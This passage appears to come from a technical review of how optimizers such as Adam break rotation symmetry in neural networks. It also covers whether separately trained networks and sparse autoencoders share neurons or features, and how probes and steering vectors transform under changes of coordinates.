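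In another experiment, Singh changed only the basis by rotating the starting weights, then trained again with Adam on 12 versions of the problem. The fitted matrix moved by 33% of its size on average, but the average error hardly changed, from 0.544 to 0.537. Reordering the coordinates and flipping some signs moved the starting weights equally far, but Adam then reached the same matrix up to rounding error.

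So changing the basis, much like changing the random seed, changed which solution Adam reached but not how good it was on average. We should expect this, because independent Gaussian starting weights of equal variance have the same distribution in every basis.

Smaller steps don't remove Adam's difference from gradient descent. Singh also trained factored models to fill in missing entries of four images that record many wavelengths for each pixel. At a learning rate of one millionth and the same training loss, scalar-Adam's matrix differed from gradient descent's by at most 0.06%, while Adam's differed by 5% to 18%. Neither Adam nor gradient descent consistently predicted the missing entries better when each used its best learning rate.

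### Training rotated twins

An ordinary training run doesn't reveal Adam's dependence on the basis. *PolarAdamW* (2026) points out that the architecture fixes the basis from the start, so there is no other basis to compare it with. Singh compared different bases by training pairs of transformers that computed the same function at initialization.

The transformers had two layers with four heads each, and learned addition modulo 47. In one copy, Singh multiplied each head's W_Q and W_K by the same random rotation, which leaves every attention score unchanged. Both copies then trained on the same data in the same order. In control pairs, Singh instead added random noise of about 10⁻⁷ to one copy's weights. The table shows the difference between the two copies' outputs on held-out sums, relative to the size of the outputs.

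| Optimizer and change to one copy | After 1 step | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, rotation | 0.0036 | 0.77 |
| Adam, noise | 0.0000003 | 0.000016 |
| SGD, rotation | 0.0000003 | 0.000020 |
| Scalar-Adam, rotation | 0.0000002 | 0.000004 |
| Muon, rotation | 0.0000002 | 0.85 |
| Muon, noise | 0.0000003 | 0.87 |

Adam separated the rotated copies on the first step. The rotated copies trained with Muon also drifted apart eventually, but so did the noisy copies, which suggests that numerical instability caused the drift.

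By the end of training with Adam, the copies' query-key products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56% on average. Since rotations don't affect this product, realigning the heads couldn't have made the two copies agree. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.23 percentage points. However, models trained on this task answered only about 40% of the held-out sums correctly, so the training data left much of the function undetermined.

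The optimizers also produced different kinds of attention. The change in the query-key products during training had an average effective rank of 12.3 with SGD, 14.2 with scalar-Adam and 17.1 with Adam. When the optimizers were compared at the same training loss, Adam's value was still 17.3.

Longer training makes the outcome harder to interpret. In six-layer character-level language models, Adam again separated rotated copies on the first step, by about 0.002, while the other optimizers kept them identical to within rounding error. By the end of training, Adam's rotated copies were about 0.37 apart, but scalar-Adam's were 0.44 apart, and so were its noisy copies. Tiny numerical differences can therefore separate two runs as much as Adam's dependence on the basis does, so the broken symmetry is clearest on the first step.

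Singh, the paper's only author, used mostly very small models. The algebra doesn't depend on size, and Singh saw the same split in attention layers as wide as those of GPT-2 small. But the 56% figure comes from a tiny model trained on an artificial task and may not carry over to large language models.

### Merging the twins and fine-tuning with LoRA

If two models differ only by a rotation, we can undo the rotation and average their weights without raising the loss. Singh tried this with the text models, using Procrustes alignment on each head. Merging models trained with Adam from starting weights that differed only by a rotation raised the loss by 0.052 nats (the unit for a loss computed with natural logarithms). Merging models from unrelated starting weights raised it by 1.72 nats. With the equivariant optimizers, merging models from rotated starting weights left the loss essentially unchanged.

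Merging the twins raised the loss by about 0.002 to 0.003 nats when they shared their first 100 training steps. When they shared the first 300, merging did not raise the loss, even though their final query-key products still differed by 28%. Singh also merged rotated and unrotated copies of GPT-2 small, fine-tuned with Adam, without raising the loss, but only after aligning them. Merging them without alignment raised the loss by about 1 nat. Models can therefore be easy to merge even if they have learned different attention.

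The factors B and A of a LoRA adapter have the same rotation symmetry. B starts at zero, so two adapters that differ only by a rotation both leave the network unchanged at first. After one step with Adam, their products BA differed by 79% of their size. With SGD, scalar-Adam and Muon, the products agreed to within rounding error.

At the end of fine-tuning on text, Adam's adapters were still 28% apart, but their losses differed by only 0.0008 nats. Averaging the two products raised the loss by less than 0.00001 nats. The basis changed what the adapters learned without noticeably affecting their performance.

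### Rotating Adam's view of a whole network

Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested larger models and a much wider range of rotations in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*. They computed gradients as usual, rotated them, computed Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotated that step back. Most of these rotations aren't weight symmetries. The widest kind mixes weights from different layers, which doesn't preserve the function a transformer computes. The experiments therefore test whether Adam benefits from the standard basis, not whether it treats equivalent models differently.

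Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for GPT-2 and 96% for a vision transformer. It had little effect on a ResNet-50, which has no attention. Rotating each neuron's incoming weights separately did no significant harm in any of the three models.

Embeddings were the most sensitive part of GPT-2. Mixing the weights of different tokens did the most damage, but rotating within each token's vector had no noticeable effect. Maes and colleagues suspect that token frequencies explain this. Adam seems to benefit from using different step sizes for common and rare tokens, but using separate step sizes for the residual-stream coordinates of a single embedding seems to matter little.

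Adam can work better in a rotated basis than in the standard one. When Maes and colleagues took the axes from the singular vectors of each layer's gradient, and updated them every few hundred steps, GPT-2 trained faster than it did without rotation.

Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, attributes Adam's advantage to the structure of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. During training, this matrix becomes nearly block-diagonal, with the strongest interactions inside small groups of weights. These groups differ greatly, so each benefits from its own step size.

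Maes and colleagues also found larger Hessian entries within these groups, but doubt that the groups can be treated as independent. For a random change to GPT-2's weights, weights in other layers contributed about five times as much to the change in the gradient as weights leading into the same neuron. The entries outside the groups are individually small, but there are far more of them.

Much of Adam's speed seems to come with a step that depends on the coordinates. Orvieto and Gower found that signum closed 96% of the perplexity gap between SGD and Adam in 160-million-parameter language models.

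A rotation can also change the kind of function Adam learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. One class formed a single cluster and the other formed two, so the best boundary was bent. Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best one, while gradient descent learned a straight line.

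When the researchers rotated the points by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight line, and it was worse than gradient descent's. Rotating a layer's inputs is equivalent to rotating the rows of its weight matrix, so this is another effect of Adam's dependence on the axes. DePavia and colleagues proved that, for a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the current gradient, every rotation, however small, has this effect on some set of points.

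One remedy is to choose Adam's axes from the gradients. This method averages the product ggᵀ, where g is the gradient, over many settings of the weights and runs Adam along the eigenvectors of the result. If the data rotate, these eigenvectors rotate with them, and so does the decision boundary that Adam learns.

### Why would features line up with the axes?

Rotating a trained model's internal spaces changes how its function is written down, but not the function itself. Rotating the same model before training with Adam can change which function it learns, so the basis in which the weights are stored may partly explain why training produced a particular function.

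Equivariance also helps explain why models trained with SGD have no special residual-stream axes. If the starting weights are Gaussian, any rotation of them is equally likely. An equivariant optimizer turns rotated starting weights into a rotated trained model, so every rotation of the trained model is also equally likely, and no axis can be special on average. This argument holds only if the model has the rotation symmetry throughout training. Separate normalisation gains break that symmetry, which may be why they caused the outliers to return in models trained with OrthoAdam.

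With Adam, the same argument covers only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. It still implies that every coordinate has the same chance of becoming an outlier if the architecture treats them alike, and the large coordinates in Pythia did change with the random seed. But the axes as a group can now differ from all other directions.

Adam can favour the axes, but this doesn't explain why large values gather on a few of them. In the two-weight example, its first step turns (3, 1), which lies close to an axis, into (1, 1), which is as far from both axes as possible. In a wide layer, a vector with equal numbers of 1s and −1s has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. Each step of this kind spreads the change evenly over the coordinates, so the concentration must develop over many steps.

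Adam's treatment of small gradients may contribute. *Dead Directions* examines adding the same number to every output score, a shift that doesn't change the softmax output. Adam is equivariant under this shift, but it amplifies random noise along that direction well above its level under SGD. Adam also amplifies the weak but persistent gradients that keep outlier coordinates large. Neither effect explains why only a few coordinates grow so much.

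It is even less clear whether Adam aligns concepts with coordinates. Singh compared fitted matrices and outputs, Maes and colleagues compared training speed, and DePavia and colleagues compared decision boundaries. A more direct test would be to train the same language model once with Adam and once with scalar-Adam, then count how many residual-stream coordinates track a single concept in each version.

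## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same neurons or directions?

If training favours some axes over others, separate training runs might settle on the same ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) describes two possibilities. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, networks that start from different random weights learn similar individual neurons, apart from their order. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, their activation spaces are similar, but the axes are rotated arbitrarily from one network to the next.

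Two networks trained from different random seeds don't compute exactly the same function, so no weight symmetry turns one into the other. Researchers instead run both networks on the same inputs and measure how closely they can match one network's activations to the other's by rotating the activations or reordering the neurons.

### Rotating or reordering one network to fit another

Suppose two layers have n neurons each. We store their activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation Q that minimises

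‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀYᵀX)

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries of a matrix and tr adds up its diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. If we factor YᵀX into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries, the best choice is Q = UVᵀ.

To test whether individual neurons match, we allow only reorderings of the neurons. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best reordering without trying all n! of them. If every neuron has the same variance, the best reordering gives the pairing with the highest average correlation.

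For example, suppose one network has two uncorrelated neurons, a and b, with equal variance, and the other has (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A rotation maps the first pair exactly onto the second, but the best one-to-one matching of neurons has an average correlation of only 0.71. With 512 such uncorrelated neurons and a random rotation, the average would be about 0.13.

Every reordering of neurons is a rotation, so Procrustes alignment fits at least as well as the best pairing. A good Procrustes fit is therefore compatible with both hypotheses, and distinguishing them requires a measure that changes under rotation.

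### Do the neurons match?

In the limit of infinite width, two training runs should produce the same neurons, because the randomness in the starting weights averages out. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether practical networks approach this limit. They trained pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, at up to 32 times the standard width. The correlation between paired neurons stayed well below 1 and barely changed as width grew. At every width except the narrowest, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

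A network can depend heavily on its own axes even though another run would have produced different ones. Brown and colleagues also took a convolutional network with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation just before the first layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights. Godfrey and colleagues had seen a similar loss of accuracy after rotating a single layer.

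Khosla and Williams found evidence of convergence using a score that also works for layers of different sizes. If xᵢ and yⱼ are the activations of neurons i and j, centred and scaled to length 1, the score is

max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢ · yⱼ

Each neuron in a layer has equal weight, and P divides that weight among the neurons in the other layer. When the layers are the same size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

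A simpler method pairs each neuron with its closest counterpart, but it makes wide layers look similar to everything. Suppose layers X and Y have nothing in common, and a wider layer Z contains copies of all their neurons. The simpler method gives a perfect score to both pairs, X with Z and Y with Z. Khosla and Williams's score is 0.5 for each pair, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart in the other layer.

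In convolutional image classifiers, the score was highest with no rotation and fell steadily as one network's activations were rotated away from its neuron axes. This happened for networks with different random seeds, for two different architectures (ResNet-20 and VGG-16), and for networks trained on different image sets. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, rotation should have made no difference.

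These findings are compatible because the two groups compared the neurons with different baselines. If paired neurons had an average correlation of 0.4, and rotation reduced it to 0.2, the axes would match much better than chance, but most neurons would still lack a close counterpart. The convergent basis hypothesis is then partly true, but not in the strong form that would let us take any neuron in one network and find the same neuron in another.

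The rotation test also can't show that training caused the agreement. Rotating the activations mixes the outputs of many ReLUs, so the results look less like the output of any single ReLU. Even two untrained networks might therefore match best along their neuron axes. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, untrained networks matched better than trained ones.

When two networks share a few early layers, their later neurons become much more alike. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first blocks into another, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Sharing just two blocks substantially raised the correlation between paired neurons in ConvNeXt models and vision transformers. It also made it easier to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other without the trained stitching layer that Godfrey and colleagues used.

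One possible explanation is that the residual stream carries the early axes forward. Brown and colleagues tested this by removing the nonlinearity that normally follows each skip connection in a ResNet-20. This made little difference, so a purely linear residual stream doesn't seem to be the cause. Later layers may instead adapt to whatever features the early layers supply.

### Merging networks

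If two networks had the same neurons in a different order, we could reorder one to match the other and average their weights. Git Re-Basin, a 2023 method by Ainsworth and colleagues, popularized this idea. In the results that Brown and colleagues review, the error of wide CIFAR-10 classifiers rose by less than 2 percentage points along a straight line between the weights of two networks matched this way. The rise was much larger for ImageNet classifiers, though it shrank with width.

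Successful merging is weak evidence that wide networks learn the same neurons. Brown and colleagues found that wider networks are easier to average even without reordering their neurons. Averaging a trained network with a random one also does less damage when the networks are wider, so wide networks seem to tolerate the other network's weights as if they were noise.

In transformers, reordering neurons leaves out the rotations inside attention heads. Zhang and colleagues include them by applying Procrustes alignment to the weights. For heads 1 and 2, and leaving out biases, they factor

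W_Q1 W_Q2ᵀ + W_K1 W_K2ᵀ = UΣVᵀ

and use UVᵀ to rotate the queries and keys of head 1 towards those of head 2. Values and outputs get a separate rotation. This brought the weights of two vision transformers closer together than reordering alone did.

The merged models improved only slightly. Plain averaging of the vision transformers gave 7.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without alignment and 10.2% with it, where guessing would give 10%. With the best merging method, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 32.5%. The largest gain was for DeBERTa language models that label names in text, whose score on unfamiliar data rose from 10.8 to 23.3. RoBERTa models hardly changed in the same test.

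The language models in these tests were fine-tuned from a single pretrained model, so their heads had little chance to become rotated relative to one another. Undoing a rotation helps only if rotation accounts for most of the difference between the models. The poor results for vision transformers are consistent with Singh's finding that alignment made rotated twins easy to merge, but not models with unrelated starting weights.

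### Could a hard task force neurons to match?

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that neurons must match under certain conditions. They call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one layer's values before the nonlinearity into the other's without losing information. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match except for scale.

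Their first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers, with a ReLU in between. Where the input z₁ to a neuron in network A crosses zero, the neuron switches on or off, and the values in A's next layer change slope abruptly. The affine map from that layer to the corresponding layer of network B can't remove this change in slope, so B's values must also change slope there.

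Only a neuron that switches on or off where z₁ is zero can produce the bend. Its input is an affine function of A's values and is zero exactly where z₁ is zero, so it must be a multiple of z₁. In the earlier example, the neurons a and b would bend along a = 0 and b = 0, but (a + b)/√2 would bend along a + b = 0. These networks could therefore be weakly aligned before the ReLU but not at the next layer.

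The argument covers only neurons that the task uses. The data must cross a neuron's boundary, and the next layer must read its output. Let d be the number of neurons in A's layer and m the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of this design can reach a given loss. Then

share of A's neurons that match ≥ m/d

If a task needs 300 neurons in a layer of 400, at least 75% of them must have a counterpart in B. Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of how hard the task is for that layer.

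Another theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer compared. If the networks are also minimal, roughly meaning that no layer contains redundant neurons, the neurons in the layer before it must match. This makes the layer before that match, and so on back through the network. Any exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

Real networks agree only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version with errors. If e is the mismatch at the last layer compared, the share of neurons in an earlier layer that match with accuracy θ is at least

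1 − e² · (L₁L₂ … L_k)² / ((1 − θ)² d)

where each L limits how much the error can grow over one of the k layers in between. These factors multiply. If the error can triple at each of five layers, the term subtracted from 1 grows by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Yamins and Nayebi leave the constants for real architectures to future work, so the bound may guarantee nothing in practice.

Minimality is also a strong assumption. Networks 32 times wider than usual probably contain many neurons that CIFAR-10 doesn't require, so m/d could be small. In that case, the poor matching that Brown and colleagues found wouldn't contradict the theorem. Yamins and Nayebi think m/d is often moderate or high in practice, because tasks such as predicting text are very broad. They suggest measuring it by pruning neurons or retraining narrower networks. They also leave open whether training reaches the exceptional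 weights more often than one would expect from the weights' zero volume.

For transformers, they find that MLP neurons can be forced to match, as can attention heads up to the symmetries inside each head. The residual stream is forced to match only up to an affine map. The convergent basis hypothesis could therefore hold for MLP neurons while the arbitrary basis hypothesis holds for the residual stream. If a 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues looked at the residual stream, this would also explain why it found little sign of matching axes in vision transformers.

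### Do two SAEs trained on one model find the same features?

SAEs might find matching directions in models whose axes don't match. But before we compare SAEs from different models, we need to know how well two SAEs trained on the same model agree. Both receive the same activations, so there is no rotation to undo, and any disagreement comes from the SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature its direction. They paired features with the Hungarian algorithm and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1.) Two SAEs trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data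 in the same order, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Agreement is generally higher for smaller dictionaries. The table combines these results with those of *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). The models and matching rules differ, so only the broad trend is comparable.

| Source | Features in the SAE | Share matched across seeds |
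|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |

Some unmatched features are meaningful. One SAE in Paulo and Belrose's study had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the other had no counterpart. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active agreed less with each other than those trained with a penalty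 on total activity.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. They matched features by decoder direction alone and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

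The unstable features of different SAEs also spanned similar parts of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs learn the same region but with different axes, which is the arbitrary basis hypothesis applied to part of the space. However, some overlap between runs is unsurprising because the region is large. Its effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable features.

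Part of the instability may arise because an SAE's encoder and decoder can be trained separately. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives this explanation and links each feature's encoder and decoder directions by requiring their dot product to equal 1.

### Moving an SAE from one model to another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that the residual streams of separately trained models contain the same features, but in bases that differ by a random rotation.

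The main test used nine copies of Pythia-70m with different random seeds. McCann applied an SAE trained on one copy to the activations of the other eight, at seven places in the residual stream. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. It ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative in all the later layers. After a single Procrustes rotation of the activations, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

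Such a large improvement shows that a rotation can align something important about the activations, but this may not be the features. In McCann's smaller experiment, on two-layer transformers that track nested brackets, rotated activations from another model scored 0.976 to 0.990. As a control, Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the original activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. The noise contains none of the model's features beyond that mean and covariance, so a rotation could restore most of the score just by aligning the directions in which activations vary most.

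A more direct test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. McCann ran one SAE on the activations of two Pythia models and correlated each feature's activity between them. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the models were aligned by rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 afterwards. Between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The models therefore have a good deal in common after alignment, but many features still behave differently.

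McCann also reports that SAEs trained separately on each model have very similar decoder directions, even without rotation. At intermediate layers, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest counterpart averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoder directions match while the encoders read from rotated bases.

This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. An SAE's decoder writes into the same space that its encoder reads, so rotating the space should rotate the decoder directions too. These SAEs had 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, so if their directions were random relative to each other, a feature's closest counterpart would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.16. The reported agreement is also surprisingly high compared with the agreement between SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on a single model.

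Shared starting weights could explain the resemblance between the SAEs. McCann doesn't report whether the SAEs started from the same random weights. He also trained them on only 65,536 tokens, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. After such short training, SAEs with the same starting weights could still resemble each other, whatever the models had learned.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, also started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed explains why another group could match features between layers. Unless the SAEs are trained from different starting weights, McCann's decoder similarities can't show that the models share features.

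Steering vectors also failed to transfer between the Pythia models. McCann built vectors for sentiment, the recipient's name in a sentence, and the size of numbers, then added them unchanged to other copies. They changed the outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but he measured it with KL divergence, which gives the size of a change and not its direction, so the vectors could have just disrupted the other models.

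Rotating the steering vectors first might fix this, but that is only a prediction in McCann's post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*. In the small bracket models, one vector transferred without rotation. It changed the model's count of open brackets, which all the models read out through the same frozen weights. Sharing some weights can give separately trained networks common directions, as in Brown and colleagues' experiments with frozen layers.

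### Do the models differ only by a random rotation?

McCann uses two tests to support the claim that the fitted rotation R is random. The first measures R's distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every coordinate in place. The distance averaged 31.99 across the Pythia models, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should give about 32. The second examines the eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles through which it turns different planes. Their distribution closely matched that of random rotations.

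Neither test can distinguish a random rotation from a simple reordering. The distance depends only on the diagonal of R:

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

Suppose we shift all 512 coordinates by one place. The matrix for this shift has only zeros on its diagonal, so the distance is exactly 32, and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle, as they nearly are for a random rotation. The matrix would pass both tests even though every coordinate in one model has an exact counterpart in the other.

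McCann therefore also looked for the reordering closest to R. Its distance from R was 29.6, so R is not close to a reordering, and most coordinates of one model have no counterpart in another. This is good evidence for the arbitrary basis hypothesis in the residual stream.

A random-looking R shows that the two sets of axes are unrelated, but not that the models are otherwise the same. Procrustes alignment always returns a rotation, even for two models with nothing in common, and that rotation would probably look random too. Whether the models share features depends on how well their activations agree after the rotation, and the feature correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 are far from perfect agreement.

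The small bracket models make this gap clearer, because McCann could compare their weights directly. McCann searched over reorderings of heads and neurons, scalings of neurons, rotations inside heads and a rotation of the residual stream. The search recovered an exact match between a model and itself. For models trained from different seeds, the remaining squared difference in the worst-matched matrix was at least 0.26, far above McCann's threshold of 0.001.

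Removing the same component from two aligned models also had different effects, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69. Most of these models gave nearly identical outputs but computed them in different ways, so they weren't rotated copies of one another.

A less restrictive map may capture more of what models share. McCann cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, who used affine maps to transfer SAE weights between language models of different sizes. The transferred weights gave SAE training on the larger model a better starting point. This supports the idea that models share linear structure, but not that a rotation alone relates them.

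### Can random rotations coexist with Adam's preferred axes?

Adam breaks the rotation symmetry of training and probably contributes to outlier coordinates, so we might expect the rotation R between two models trained from different seeds to map the outlier coordinates of one onto those of the other. If training had full rotation symmetry, we would expect R to be random.

McCann's tests would hardly detect this, because only a few coordinates have extremely large values. If R mapped five such coordinates exactly onto five others and were random everywhere else, the distance to the closest reordering would fall by only about 0.15.

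The reported distance is compatible with some such matches. In a random rotation of 512 dimensions, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.13, so the closest reordering should typically be at a distance of at least 29.8. The measured distance is slightly smaller, at 29.6. But this difference would also disappear if McCann's matching allowed coordinates to change sign, so it's only a hint. Listing the largest entries of R and checking whether they connect outlier coordinates would settle the question.

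The axes persist much more within a single training run than between seeds. McCann compared one Pythia-70m model at steps 3,000 and 143,000 and found a distance of 16.81 between R and the identity, which means that the diagonal entries of R averaged 0.72, compared with about 0 for different seeds. An SAE transferred between the two checkpoints scored −0.86 without rotation and 0.73 with it. SAEs can therefore transfer very badly even when most coordinates are largely preserved, so their failure to transfer between seeds is not by itself evidence of a random rotation.

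## Which measurements of a direction survive a change of coordinates?

A rotation changes probes and steering vectors in the same way, but a stretch or shear changes them differently, even if they started as the same list of numbers.

### Reading vectors and writing vectors

Suppose we replace every activation h in some space with Dh, where D is an invertible matrix, and adjust the surrounding weights so the model still computes the same function. We add a steering vector v to an activation, so v must become Dv for h + v to become D(h + v). The decoder columns of an SAE and the columns of any weight matrix that writes into the space transform the same way.

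A probe w turns an activation into a number, w·h. To get the same number from Dh, we have to replace w with D⁻ᵀw, since

(D⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Dh) = wᵀD⁻¹Dh = w·h

SAE encoder rows follow this rule, and so do the rows of any weight matrix that reads from the space. Gradients also follow it, because the change in loss can't depend on the coordinates. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, a small change δ in the activation changes the loss by g·δ.

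The product w·v is the same in every equivalent copy of the model, by the same cancellation. It measures how far steering along v moves the probe's score. Cosines and lengths generally change. For example, the writing vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If D triples the first coordinate, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is now 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 0.8.

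Suppose (1, 1) is both a steering vector and a probe. The stretch turns the steering vector into (3, 1) and the probe into (1/3, 1). Their dot product is 2 before and after, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6. If D were a rotation instead, D⁻ᵀ would equal D, so the two vectors would stay identical.

Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule can convert probes into nonzero steering vectors consistently under all of GL(d). For example, the probe (1, 0) reads the first coordinate, so it stays the same when we replace the second coordinate with c·x₁ + e·x₂, for any c and any nonzero e. A consistent rule would have to give this probe a steering vector that also stays the same under all these maps, and only the zero vector does. Converting a probe into a steering vector therefore requires something extra, such as a choice of how to measure lengths and angles.

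Researchers often add probe weights directly to activations. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this a "basic type mismatch" and say it is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean.

The mismatch has measurable effects when researchers move directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used neutral text to fit linear maps between the residual streams of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. A map from model A to model B converts a steering vector for A into one for B. Moving a probe from A to B requires the transpose of the map from B to A, because B's activations have to be mapped into A's space before the original probe can be applied to them.

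When moved to Gemma with the probe rule, LLaMA's and Qwen's probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. With the steering rule, they kept between −10% and 17%, where a negative value means worse than chance. Steering vectors worked better with the steering rule in all 12 combinations of source model, target model and concept. These maps connect different models, so they aren't weight symmetries, but the algebra is the same. The two rules are identical for an orthogonal map, and probes moved with an orthogonal map did about as well as those moved with the probe rule in 10 of the 12 cases.

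### Which tools depend on the coordinates?

The table shows how the results of common tools change when we rerun the tools in new coordinates. "Equivariant" means that a writing vector is multiplied by D and a reading vector by D⁻ᵀ.

| Tool or quantity | Rotations | All of GL(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of a reading and a writing vector | Invariant | Invariant |
| Cosine similarity | Invariant | Neither |
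| Principal components | Equivariant | Neither |
| Difference of means | Equivariant | Equivariant (writing) |
| Probe without regularisation | Equivariant | Equivariant (reading), if there is a single best probe |
| Probe with a penalty on its length | Equivariant | Neither |
| Projecting out a direction at right angles | Equivariant | Neither |
| Removing a direction with a separate reading vector | Equivariant | Equivariant |
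| SAE trained with squared error | Equivariant | Neither |
| CKA | Invariant | Neither |
| Kurtosis across coordinates | Neither | Neither |

If two classes have average activations μ₁ and μ₀, a change of coordinates D turns their **difference of means**, μ₁ − μ₀, into Dμ₁ − Dμ₀ = D(μ₁ − μ₀). The calculation uses no lengths or angles, so it works in any coordinates. Researchers often rescale the result to length 1 before steering with it, but that step depends on the coordinates.

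The loss of a logistic-regression probe depends on w only through the scores w·h, so if w is the best probe in the old coordinates, D⁻ᵀw gives the same scores in the new ones and is the best probe there. But with fewer examples than dimensions, many probes usually separate the classes perfectly and no single one is best. Sadeghi and Becker note that in this case, as the regularisation penalty shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes. The width of the gap is a length, so even a probe with almost no regularisation can depend on the coordinates.

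An explicit penalty on ‖w‖² makes the fitted probe depend on the choice of coordinates. If we stretch one coordinate tenfold, a tenth of the original weight on it gives the same output and adds only a hundredth as much to the penalty. The fitted probe then relies more on that coordinate, although the activations contain the same information.

Sadeghi and Becker studied a family of directions that runs from one type of vector to the other:

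(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. If Σ is invertible, λ = 0 gives a reading vector, because D turns Σ into DΣDᵀ and the formula then gives D⁻ᵀ times the old result. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means, which is a writing vector. For intermediate values of λ, the result transforms as neither kind of vector under a general D, because D changes Σ but not the identity matrix I.

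In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best with λ close to the average variance per coordinate, and steering worked best with directions nearer the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ equal to that variance steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means when both disturbed unrelated text equally. The value of λ was set relative to the variance because a fixed λ of 1 would dominate the covariance in LLaMA, where the average variance was about 0.01, and barely matter in Gemma, where it was 4,000 to 7,000.

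**Principal components.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1, the first principal component lies along the first axis. Tripling the second coordinate raises its variance to 9, which moves the first principal component to the second axis. Any invertible linear map preserves the number of dimensions the activations span, but only rotations and uniform scaling preserve the ranking of directions by variance.

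**Projecting out a direction.** To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers often remove it from the activations. The usual formula is h − (u·h)u, where h is the activation and u is the direction scaled to length 1. The formula uses u both to calculate how much to remove and as the direction to subtract, so the result depends on which directions are perpendicular, and rescaling a coordinate can change that. For example, removing the direction (1, 1) from the activation (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5). If we triple the first coordinate before the removal, the direction becomes (3, 1) and the activation becomes (3, 0), and the removal leaves (0.3, −0.9). Tripling it after the removal gives (1.5, −0.5) instead.

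Using separate vectors for reading and writing avoids this problem:

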